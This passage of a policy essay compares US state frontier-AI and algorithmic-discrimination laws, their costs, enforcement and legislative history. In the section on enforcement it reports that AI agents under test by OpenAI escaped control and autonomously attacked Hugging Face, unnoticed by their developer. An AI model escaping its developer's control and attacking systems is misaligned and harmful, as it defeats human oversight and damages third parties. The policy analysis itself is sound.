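A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so the startup in the earlier example would have to report an incident but would not face this penalty for failing to do so.

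### The three state laws compared

New York lawmakers replaced much of their original bill with California's language but kept several important provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Federal drafts have since borrowed from the same template.

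| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten | As in California |
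| Report at each release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
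| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle critical-incident risk | None | For staff who handle critical-incident risk |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration and fees | None | Ownership statement every two years; developers pay the state's costs | Ownership statement every year; developers pay the state's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
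| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |

The laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls them a de facto national standard. The most important difference is the Illinois audit. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor with experience in frontier-model safety and no financial stake in the company. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and must report any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

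An auditor can catch a company that promises to test for weapons knowledge and skips the test. But the audit only checks whether the company follows its framework. The company still writes that framework and decides which risks are acceptable, so one that faithfully follows a weak plan could get a clean report. Starting audits in 2028 allows time to train auditors, which partly answers Frazier's objection that too few people can do the work.

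Illinois and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, so the law firm slightly overstates Illinois's whistleblower protections when it cites the channel as a step beyond California. California's protection is stronger in court. Once an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and a judge can award legal fees to an employee who wins. The Illinois Senate text contains neither rule.

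New York's regulator has more power than California's. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, for example on what companies must disclose after an incident. An earlier draft of California's law would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed it.

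### Extras in narrow laws

SB 53 is narrow, but it also sets up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute. Three members represent organised labour and three represent groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. Their plan must promote AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", recommend equitable ways to strengthen the state's technology workforce and explain how the programme could use existing public employees. Of the law's provisions, these most resemble the chip-factory rules Klein complained about.

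CalCompute has some connection to safety. The Assembly committee's staff argued that universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, and Wiener said the cluster would support research into safe deployment. A university team that could run its own tests might well find a danger that a company had missed. But the statute doesn't reserve the machines for safety research, and a biologist modelling proteins would have an equal claim to them. The framework, reporting and whistleblower rules would work just as well without CalCompute, so it fails the add-on test.

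It also does almost no harm to the rest of the law. Developers have no duties under the section, so it adds nothing to their compliance work and can't delay a safety report. It takes effect only if legislators appropriate money for it. It may have helped SB 53 pass, since the University of California and several unions supported the bill, though they may have had other reasons.

Some of the smaller requirements fail the test too. Developers must list the languages a model supports in its release report, which has little to do with catastrophic risk but takes only minutes. New York and Illinois require a private company to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A regulator needs to know whom to call in an emergency and who is legally responsible, but a list of former shareholders seems unlikely to help prevent an attack.

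The history of the California bills also counts against the idea that SB 1047 failed because of its extras. Between that bill and SB 53, legislators reduced the burden on developers by dropping the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the new board, the audits and the rules for computing clusters. All of those provisions served the core purpose. Legislators kept CalCompute, the clearest add-on, and the governor signed SB 53.

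### What companies published in 2026

Only California's law has been in force during 2026, so it provides nearly all the evidence about how these laws work. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published its compliance framework thirteen days before the law took effect. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

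By July 2026, five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published and updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and supported SB 53, still concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes the final decision. It also linked the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe, so they can't be attributed to California alone.

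Critics complain that a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a thin document, and they cite the framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The wording of the law supports the general point. A framework must describe how a company approaches each topic, but the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could define its danger threshold vaguely, say that it uses outside assessors when appropriate, and fairly argue that it had covered both topics. The case against xAI is less clear, because the institute lists it among the companies with fuller frameworks and criticizes the group as a whole.

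The penalties may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A company that promises ten specific tests and performs nine can be fined for breaking its framework, but it is much harder to prove a violation by a company that promises only "appropriate testing". Publishing the frameworks encourages more detail, because customers, journalists and rival firms can compare them. New York's requirement for detail may also help, though a court would have to decide how much is enough.

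Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 more broadly. It scored the law against ten governance principles, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the law secures "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. The low scores partly reflect the choice of principles, which call for demonstrated capabilities and new institutions that the legislature never tried to create. The distinction between intent and compliance is still fair, and the Illinois audit is meant to close that gap.

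### Costs

Industry groups told legislators that SB 53 would impose significant costs, but hard figures are scarce. We can, however, count the documents the statute requires. A large developer that released three models in a year would write three transparency reports, review its framework once and send the state four summaries of internal risk, for a total of eight routine documents. Eight such developers would produce 64, which is close to the 56 in the previous section's invented example of a narrow law and far below the 60,000 assessments in the broad one.

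The extra cost is smaller still for companies that were already doing this work. In a letter to the committee, Anthropic said the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This also means that the law changed little at first for those companies. Anthropic argued that competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a legal minimum would stop them. Anthropic has an interest in binding its rivals to rules it already follows, but its argument is sound.

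### Enforcement and the Hugging Face attack

The state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblower complaints aren't due until 1 January 2027, and the individual filings are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported or whether anyone in the government has acted on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats California's choices at this stage as important well beyond the state. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, co-wrote the report, so it is informed but not detached.

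The law's hardest test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

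This was an autonomous cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, which is very close to what the law's drafters had in mind. Yet SB 53 didn't cover it, which Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap seems to come from the law's definitions. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt, and a cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it causes mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. In September 2025, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

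That concession made the law less effective at preventing catastrophes. An attack that hurts nobody is a warning about one that might, and an agency with that goal would want to hear about it. A duty to report near misses would easily pass the add-on test. SB 53 could be much stricter about such events and remain just as narrow in purpose.

When California sued OpenAI in November, the caption of the complaint cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play some part in the case, because unfair competition claims can rest on violations of other statutes. But the attorney general could evidently use older, general laws to address an event that SB 53 had missed. In August, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

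### The case for light duties

Supporters of SB 53 would say that its modesty was deliberate. In its findings, the legislature states that the law aims "to create more transparency" and that safety will also depend on developers taking due care. It also acknowledges that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. The Assembly committee's staff called the approach "very light-touch". When he signed the bill, Newsom presented it as a way to protect the public while continuing to encourage innovation (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

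A serious argument for requiring disclosure is that legislators in 2025 knew little about which precautions worked, and the companies knew more than anyone else. Prescribing particular tests might have locked in bad ones, while requiring companies to publish their methods would give the next legislature information to use. The working group drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. Regulators could have acted sooner if they had seen that research.

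There is also a political reason to keep requirements modest, since a weak law protects people better than a strong bill that a governor vetoes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

But lobbying also shaped the result. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a bill weakened under pressure from the technology industry, and the committee's list of cuts supports that account. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, were removed. Removing the audits is the hardest change to defend as a considered choice, because Wiener's office had promoted the bill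 with the working group's phrase "trust, but verify", and the staff analysis noted that audits matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without audits, verification depends mostly on employees coming forward and the attorney general suing.

California legislators could have kept an audit requirement, as Illinois showed by enacting one nine months after SB 53 became law. At the signing, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. But California had already taken the political risk of going first, which may have made it easier for Illinois to require more.

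Starting with light duties makes the most sense if legislators later revise them. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. But those recommendations concern the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that failed in July. New York's office will be able to recommend changes to any part of New York's law.

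## What a broad algorithmic-harm law requires

Colorado's AI Act applied to ordinary organisations that use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat, however small the model. Governor Jared Polis signed the act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), on 17 May 2024. Its duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed them and later replaced the act with *Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*.

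### Which decisions and systems counted

The act's core purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that an AI system causes because of a trait such as race, age, sex or disability. A hiring program that marks down every woman's application treats women differently. Marking down every gap in employment has a differential impact, even if unintended, because more women than men take time off to raise children. Since the definition covers only unlawful discrimination, the act mostly created duties to look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited.

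Most of the duties applied to high-risk systems, which made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. The act listed eight areas for these decisions: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. This was a low bar, since even a score that a recruiter only glanced at would count if it could change which of two applicants was chosen.

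The act also listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and some chatbots. But the exclusion did not apply if the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was not high-risk anyway. The list therefore hardly changed which systems the act covered, though it may have reassured software firms.

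### What developers and deployers owed

A developer had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination it could foresee from the intended uses of its system. It also had to give each deployer documents on the system's purpose and limits, the kinds of data used to train it, how it was tested for bias, and how a person should monitor it. It had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that one had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

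Deployers owed reasonable care too. They needed a written programme for managing discrimination risk, judged against a recognised standard such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. They also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, then repeat it at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. Each assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and safeguards, and analyse whether using it could lead to discrimination. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar.

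Before a consequential decision, the deployer had to tell the person that an AI system would be involved, what the system was for and whom to contact. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to state the main reasons, including how much the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could then correct any wrong personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review where technically feasible, unless a delay would harm the person. If a deployer discovered that its system had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

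If a firm met the act's requirements, including this paperwork, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Firms could also escape liability by finding and fixing a violation themselves while following a recognised risk framework. Only the attorney general could sue under the act. But IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that Colorado counts consumer-protection violations separately for each person affected, at up to $20,000 each. Violations affecting 50 people could therefore bring $1 million in penalties, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

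Nearly every duty in Colorado's act passed the add-on test from the earlier section, because it helped someone prevent, find or prove discrimination. The explanation and appeal rights also helped people whom a program rejected because of a typing error, but they would have belonged in the act even without that benefit. The clearest exception was a rule that any AI system intended to interact with consumers must disclose that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applied even to a shop's customer-service chatbot, which makes no decisions about people. The act therefore covered a broad range of firms and decisions but had a fairly narrow purpose.

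### One employer's year under the act

Suppose a Denver company with 300 employees fills 40 jobs a year and receives 2,000 applications. It buys a tool that scores CVs, and its recruiters interview the people with the highest scores. The tool's vendor built it on a general-purpose language model, and the model's maker releases a new version four times a year. Under the act, the vendor is a developer and the company is a deployer, as National Law Review expected most employers to be.

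The company and its figures are invented, and the last column gives the assumption behind each count.

| Duty | Number in a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk programme | 1 | The act required "regular" review, and the company does it once |
| Impact assessment | 1 to 4 | 1 if no new model version counts as a substantial modification; 4 if all do and one doubles as the annual assessment |
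| Check that the tool is not discriminating | 1 | The company does the legal minimum |
| Update of the public website statement | 1 | The act required "periodic" updates |
| Notice before a decision | 2,000 | Every applicant lives in Colorado and applies once |
| Statement of reasons after a rejection | 1,960 | The tool's score plays a part in every rejection |
| Appeal | 98 | 5 percent of rejected applicants appeal |
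| Report to the attorney general | 0 | The company discovers no discrimination |

The total is four to seven internal documents, 3,960 messages to applicants and 98 appeals. The company must give all 1,960 rejected applicants a chance to correct their data and appeal, but it can offer both in the rejection letter.

The act required the company to repeat its impact assessment after a substantial modification, defined as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. A new version that only runs faster would not count. But the company cannot see inside the model, and the vendor may not know how its supplier trained the new version. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a fresh assessment for every new version, even if the act did not require one.

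Software can send the 2,000 notices almost for free. The letters to rejected applicants are harder because each must state the main reasons for the rejection, and a language model's explanation of its score may be unreliable. People must handle the appeals, which would take 49 hours at half an hour each.

California's estimates for similar duties give a rough idea of the cost. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) reports that economists working for the state expected a privacy risk assessment to take 120 hours in the first year, at an average of $56.40 an hour. They expected a programmer to spend 240 to 360 hours, at $91.14 an hour, on notices and opt-outs for automated decisions. They put costs in later years at 15 to 30 percent of the first year's. If Colorado's duties took as long, the company would spend about $31,000 to $42,000 in the first year, including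 the appeals. It would then spend about $6,400 to $14,000 a year if it updated the assessment annually. Four updates a year, each costing 30 percent of the original assessment, would raise the top of that range to $20,000. After the first year, the company would spend between $3 and $10 per applicant.

A company with 49 employees could have avoided preparing the internal documents if it used the tool as the vendor intended, did not train it on its own data and passed on the vendor's impact assessment. It would still have had to give every applicant the notices, reasons and appeals. If the 300-person company had sent no notices, the theoretical maximum penalty would have been $40 million. A court would have been very unlikely to impose anything close to that, but the figure could easily have alarmed a company that had never employed an AI engineer.

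*Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes limiting such costs through "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. These triggers would suit notices and first drafts of assessments better than the appeals, since using AI to do the human review of an AI decision would defeat the purpose.

### How the bundle grew in Texas

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced a much more crowded bill for the 2025 session, HB 1709. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* started from much the same machinery as Colorado's act, with reasonable care, developer reports, annual impact assessments and a right of appeal. The first version, which legislators later cut back heavily, then added:

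- a duty on distributors, such as companies that resell AI systems, to withdraw or disable any high-risk system that they had reason to know broke the rules;
- bans on uses such as social scoring, subliminal manipulation and identifying people from face images gathered online;
- a ten-member AI Council, with power to write standards for ethical AI, advise state agencies and investigate whether technology companies were censoring competitors or users;
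- a "sandbox" programme that let companies test systems for up to three years without following all the rules;
- new privacy rights, including a right to know whether an AI system uses one's personal data;
- grants to train workers and high-school students for jobs in AI.

If the bill's core purpose was to prevent discrimination, the training grants, the bans on sexual deepfakes and the inquiry into censorship all fail the add-on test. But the bill's stated purposes were broader and included advancing "the responsible development and use" of AI. Almost any provision about AI serves a goal that vague, so a sponsor can make add-ons pass the test by stating the purpose broadly enough.

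The additions also created drafting problems. One ban covered any system that "is capable of producing" certain illegal images, which could include most general image generators, even those whose makers block such requests. The bill counted hiring as a consequential decision, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so a court might have concluded that job applicants, the people in the worked example, had no protection. The definition matches the one in the state's privacy law, where it makes more sense.

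Texas's HB 1709 had more goals than Colorado's law but may have covered fewer firms. It exempted small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, a category that includes many manufacturers with 500 employees or more. An AI output counted as a substantial factor in a decision only if it weighed more heavily than any other factor. The 300-person company might have had no duties under the bill, either because it was small enough to be exempt or because its recruiters relied mainly on interviews.

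### Ball's case against the broad bills

In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that HB 1709 went much further than SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom had vetoed. He noted that both bills relied on a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 imposed it only on developers of the most expensive models, for harms above $500 million, while HB 1709 imposed it on developers, distributors and business users of models of any size or cost, for any unlawful discrimination. A retailer that SB 1047 would not have covered would have had to write impact assessments under HB 1709.

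Ball illustrated the burden with one employer filling one job. The employer might use separate AI systems to write the job description, place advertisements, screen out bots, filter applicants, schedule interviews, read CVs and set a salary. He thought each would probably need its own assessment, repeated every year and after each substantial modification, which happens "almost monthly" for frontier language models. Seven violations could cost between $350,000 and $1.4 million.

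His claim about the bill's reach is better supported than some of these details. The bill clearly covers filtering applicants and perhaps covers advertising, since an algorithm that shows a vacancy mainly to men affects who can apply. But scheduling software rarely carries the most weight in deciding who gets a job. A modification counted only if it increased the risk of discrimination, so many monthly updates would not trigger a new assessment. The top of his range uses the maximum fine for banned uses and violations that a company can't fix. For ordinary missing assessments, seven fines would total at most $700,000, and the company would first get 30 days to fix the problem.

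Rinehart's central comparison still holds after these corrections, and official estimates of working hours, though all guesses, support it. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. Rinehart notes that the department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. The official figures for the California rules in the worked example imply 360 to 480 hours per business in the first year. That would total at least 4.7 million hours if the rules reached a quarter of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law, and could total 25 million if they reached all of them.

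The hours per firm are similar, so almost all of the gap comes from the number of firms, as the earlier load formula predicts. Industry groups said the Commerce Department's figure was far too low, but even if the true burden were ten times that figure, the broad rules would still take more than 90 times as many hours. The comparison is imperfect, because firms would have had to do less for the proposed federal reports than under SB 1047, and California's rules cover privacy as well as automated decisions.

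### Where the cost estimates come from

*The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), another of Ball's Hyperdimensional essays, listed ten states considering measures like Colorado's. Ball argued that these broad bills were similar enough to the European Union's AI Act for its cost estimates to apply to them. He cited the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, as saying that the AI Act could add up to 17 percent to a company's spending on AI, though 5 to 15 percent would be more typical.

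CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) had already corrected a similar use of the think tank's numbers. It explains that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems at companies that were doing none of the required work. The range of 5 to 15 percent was the European Commission's forecast of the share of AI systems that would be high-risk, and Ball appears to have mistaken it for a cost. If 10 percent of systems are high-risk and each costs 17 percent more, total AI spending rises by about 1.7 percent, assuming that spending is spread evenly across systems.

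The share of high-risk systems is open to dispute. Whittaker's *EU AI Act* describes a survey of more than 100 European AI startups, which suggested that at least a third of systems would be high-risk. That would bring the total to about 5.6 percent, but startups have a reason to expect the worst of a law that regulates them. Ball also reasonably points out that the think tank did its work before ChatGPT, when most AI systems were built for one narrow task. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites the 17 percent figure as an upper limit on compliance's share of an AI system's total expense.

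The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the European Parliament's strictest proposal would cost developers of general-purpose models 0.07 to 1.34 percent of their investment in a model. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so low estimates helped its case. Ball's error made the broad bills look more expensive than his source supported, but he was probably right that they would be a heavier burden on the firms they covered, because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small AI budget.

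Rinehart, who thinks that official estimates are usually too low, asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude and Grok estimated that the first California risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official 120. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure. He admitted that all the estimates were "heroic". Later that year, in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), he used four language models to estimate that a similar bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. Even $2 million is about nine times the highest cost that the official hours imply for the company in the worked example.

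Estimates of compliance hours from a chatbot playing a compliance officer are weak evidence because they aren't based on timesheets. The official estimates are only somewhat better, since they came from conversations with people in the industry and the economists' own judgement. Colorado's original act produced no compliance invoices to check them against.

### The civil-rights case

Supporters of the broad laws start from harms that have already happened. Ball himself describes a system that recommended care for hospital patients. Its developers trained it on past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it recommended less care for them. In a federal case against Meta, the government alleged that the company's algorithms showed housing ads for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black users, and ads for mostly white areas disproportionately to white users.

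Colorado's act was aimed at errors such as using past spending to measure medical need. It required developers to document how they examined "the suitability of data sources" and possible biases. Someone who took that requirement seriously would have asked whether spending was a good measure of need, but a hurried compliance officer might not have.

Ball accepts that some of this evidence is "quite damning" but doubts that it justifies such expensive laws. He cites a Washington Post survey that found only eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition. That is reassuring about policing, but it reveals little about hiring or lending, and arrests were not among Colorado's consequential decisions. Wrongful rejections are also harder to detect than wrongful arrests, because a job applicant rejected by a program usually gets only a form letter.

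This is also the best answer to Ball's argument that existing civil-rights and consumer law can deal with discrimination after the fact. An applicant who doesn't know that a program scored her CV has little reason to sue. Even if she knows, she sees only her own rejection, and showing bias takes the results for everyone who applied. The employer has those results but may never examine them unless it has a duty to. Responsibility is also unclear when a vendor designs the tool and an employer uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant sued a software company under existing law, and in 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent.

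Federal enforcement has weakened as well. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the kind of discrimination a hiring program is most likely to cause without anyone intending it. This gives states that want such cases investigated more reason to do it themselves.

By contrast, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators who respond to each new technology with special rules entrench large companies and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". Colorado's definitions of a substantial factor and a substantial modification illustrate his concern well. But the act displaced no existing discrimination law and stated that it left other legal claims untouched. Its notices could even have made the old laws work better by telling people they might have a claim.

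Supporters can also argue that one law for all sectors is simpler than many. A hospital hires nurses, treats patients and offers payment plans, so separate AI laws for employment, health and lending would give it three sets of definitions and perhaps three kinds of assessment. Colorado's act covered all three areas in one law. But it had to make special arrangements for banks, insurers, federally approved products and some health-care recommendations, which reduces the advantage. A national employer would also lose the advantage if ten states passed ten different versions.

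### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has a smaller law of the same kind. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city's consumer and worker agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble catching employers that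 did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

New York's law has this enforcement overload even though it has one purpose and covers one kind of decision. Colorado's attorney general would have had to monitor eight areas. Ball notes that employers in New York can also avoid the law altogether by having a person give the program's recommendations a cursory look. Colorado's low bar for a substantial factor would have prevented this, but it would also have covered many more systems.

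Even an employer that obeys may learn little from its audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. For tools that score applicants, the city has auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit finds equal rates for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

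*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) reviewed audits from the law's first years and also found problems with its metrics, data and coverage of demographic groups. Both teams work for companies that sell AI auditing, so they have a commercial interest in more thorough audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic about medians. None of these findings shows whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

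Colorado's law would have relied less on a single number, since its assessments had to analyse the risk of discrimination and describe what the company had done about it. But those assessments would have stayed in the company's files unless the attorney general asked for them, and even then they would have been exempt from public-records requests. New York at least makes employers publish their audit results, so a journalist or rejected applicant can notice when they are missing.

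## What happened to the broad laws in the states and in Europe

No company ever had to comply with Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Legislators postponed it once and then replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect. Elsewhere, the sponsor of a broad Texas bill dropped most of the duties in it, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, Connecticut's House twice let one die, and the European Union postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act.

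Lobbyists, federal lawyers and sceptical governors worked against these laws, so the everything-bagel complaint, that they tried to do too much, may not fully explain what happened to them. Colorado's case is the best documented, and the order of events there helps to separate these causes.

### Colorado's second thoughts

Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, wrote the act with James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut. They planned identical bills that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's version. Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he pressed on, and the bill passed 41–22 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate. Rodriguez had already narrowed the bill before the final votes. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis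 signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) quotes him telling senators that it had started with "a much broader scope of technologies".

Polis signed the bill while asking legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He worried that it would hold back a growing industry and add to a patchwork of state rules. The attorney general's office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

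Less than a month later, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) published an open letter promising to revise the act. Polis had signed it as governor, Rodriguez had written it as a state senator, and Weiser would enforce it as attorney general. They relayed local businesses' warning that a broad definition of AI, combined with duties to disclose in advance, could impose "prohibitively high costs". They proposed to focus the law on developers and spare small companies that use AI only inside software they have bought. They also wanted the state to investigate discrimination after the fact instead of requiring disclosure beforehand.

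The first attempt at a rewrite, SB 25-318, came late in the 2025 session. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) called it inadequate and asked for a year's delay if legislators couldn't fix it in time. He argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, so the duties would reach organisations that were unprepared for them. He suggested that deployers might be required to disclose that they use AI, but that developers should handle impact assessments, and small startups should be exempt even from those. He also warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his own department, which would have to enforce the law.

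Polis, Weiser, a US senator, two members of Congress and Denver's mayor also asked the legislature that month to postpone the act until January 2027, as xAI (2026) noted in a lawsuit. The legislature did not rewrite or postpone the act.

Polis then added the act to the agenda of an August special session he had called mainly to deal with a budget shortfall. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* counts four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Democratic leaders thought on Sunday night that they had a deal, but by Monday it was falling apart, mainly over how far developers and deployers should each be liable when their technology discriminates, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Rodriguez told the Senate that finding a path that worked for everyone had become "impossible", the newspaper also reported.

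The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes the collapse to opposition from business and technology leaders. The sponsors cut their bill down to a change of date, which the Senate passed 32–2 even though senators could not agree on what should follow the delay. Polis signed the bill on 28 August, moving the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law with Further Changes Anticipated* (2025).

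### The xAI lawsuit

In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up published a new framework. It dropped both bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, and relied on notices to consumers instead. The governor's office said both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported it.

On 9 April, before any legislator had introduced a bill based on the framework, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act. xAI argued that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI also claimed that the act burdened interstate commerce, left key terms unconstitutionally vague, and violated equal protection.

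The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump issued in December 2025. The department objected in particular that the act told companies to prevent discrimination while expressly allowing them to use AI to increase diversity.

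Weiser joined xAI and the department in asking the court to pause the case, and said he would not enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules. StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights group, who objected that it was "well past time" for the protections to take effect.

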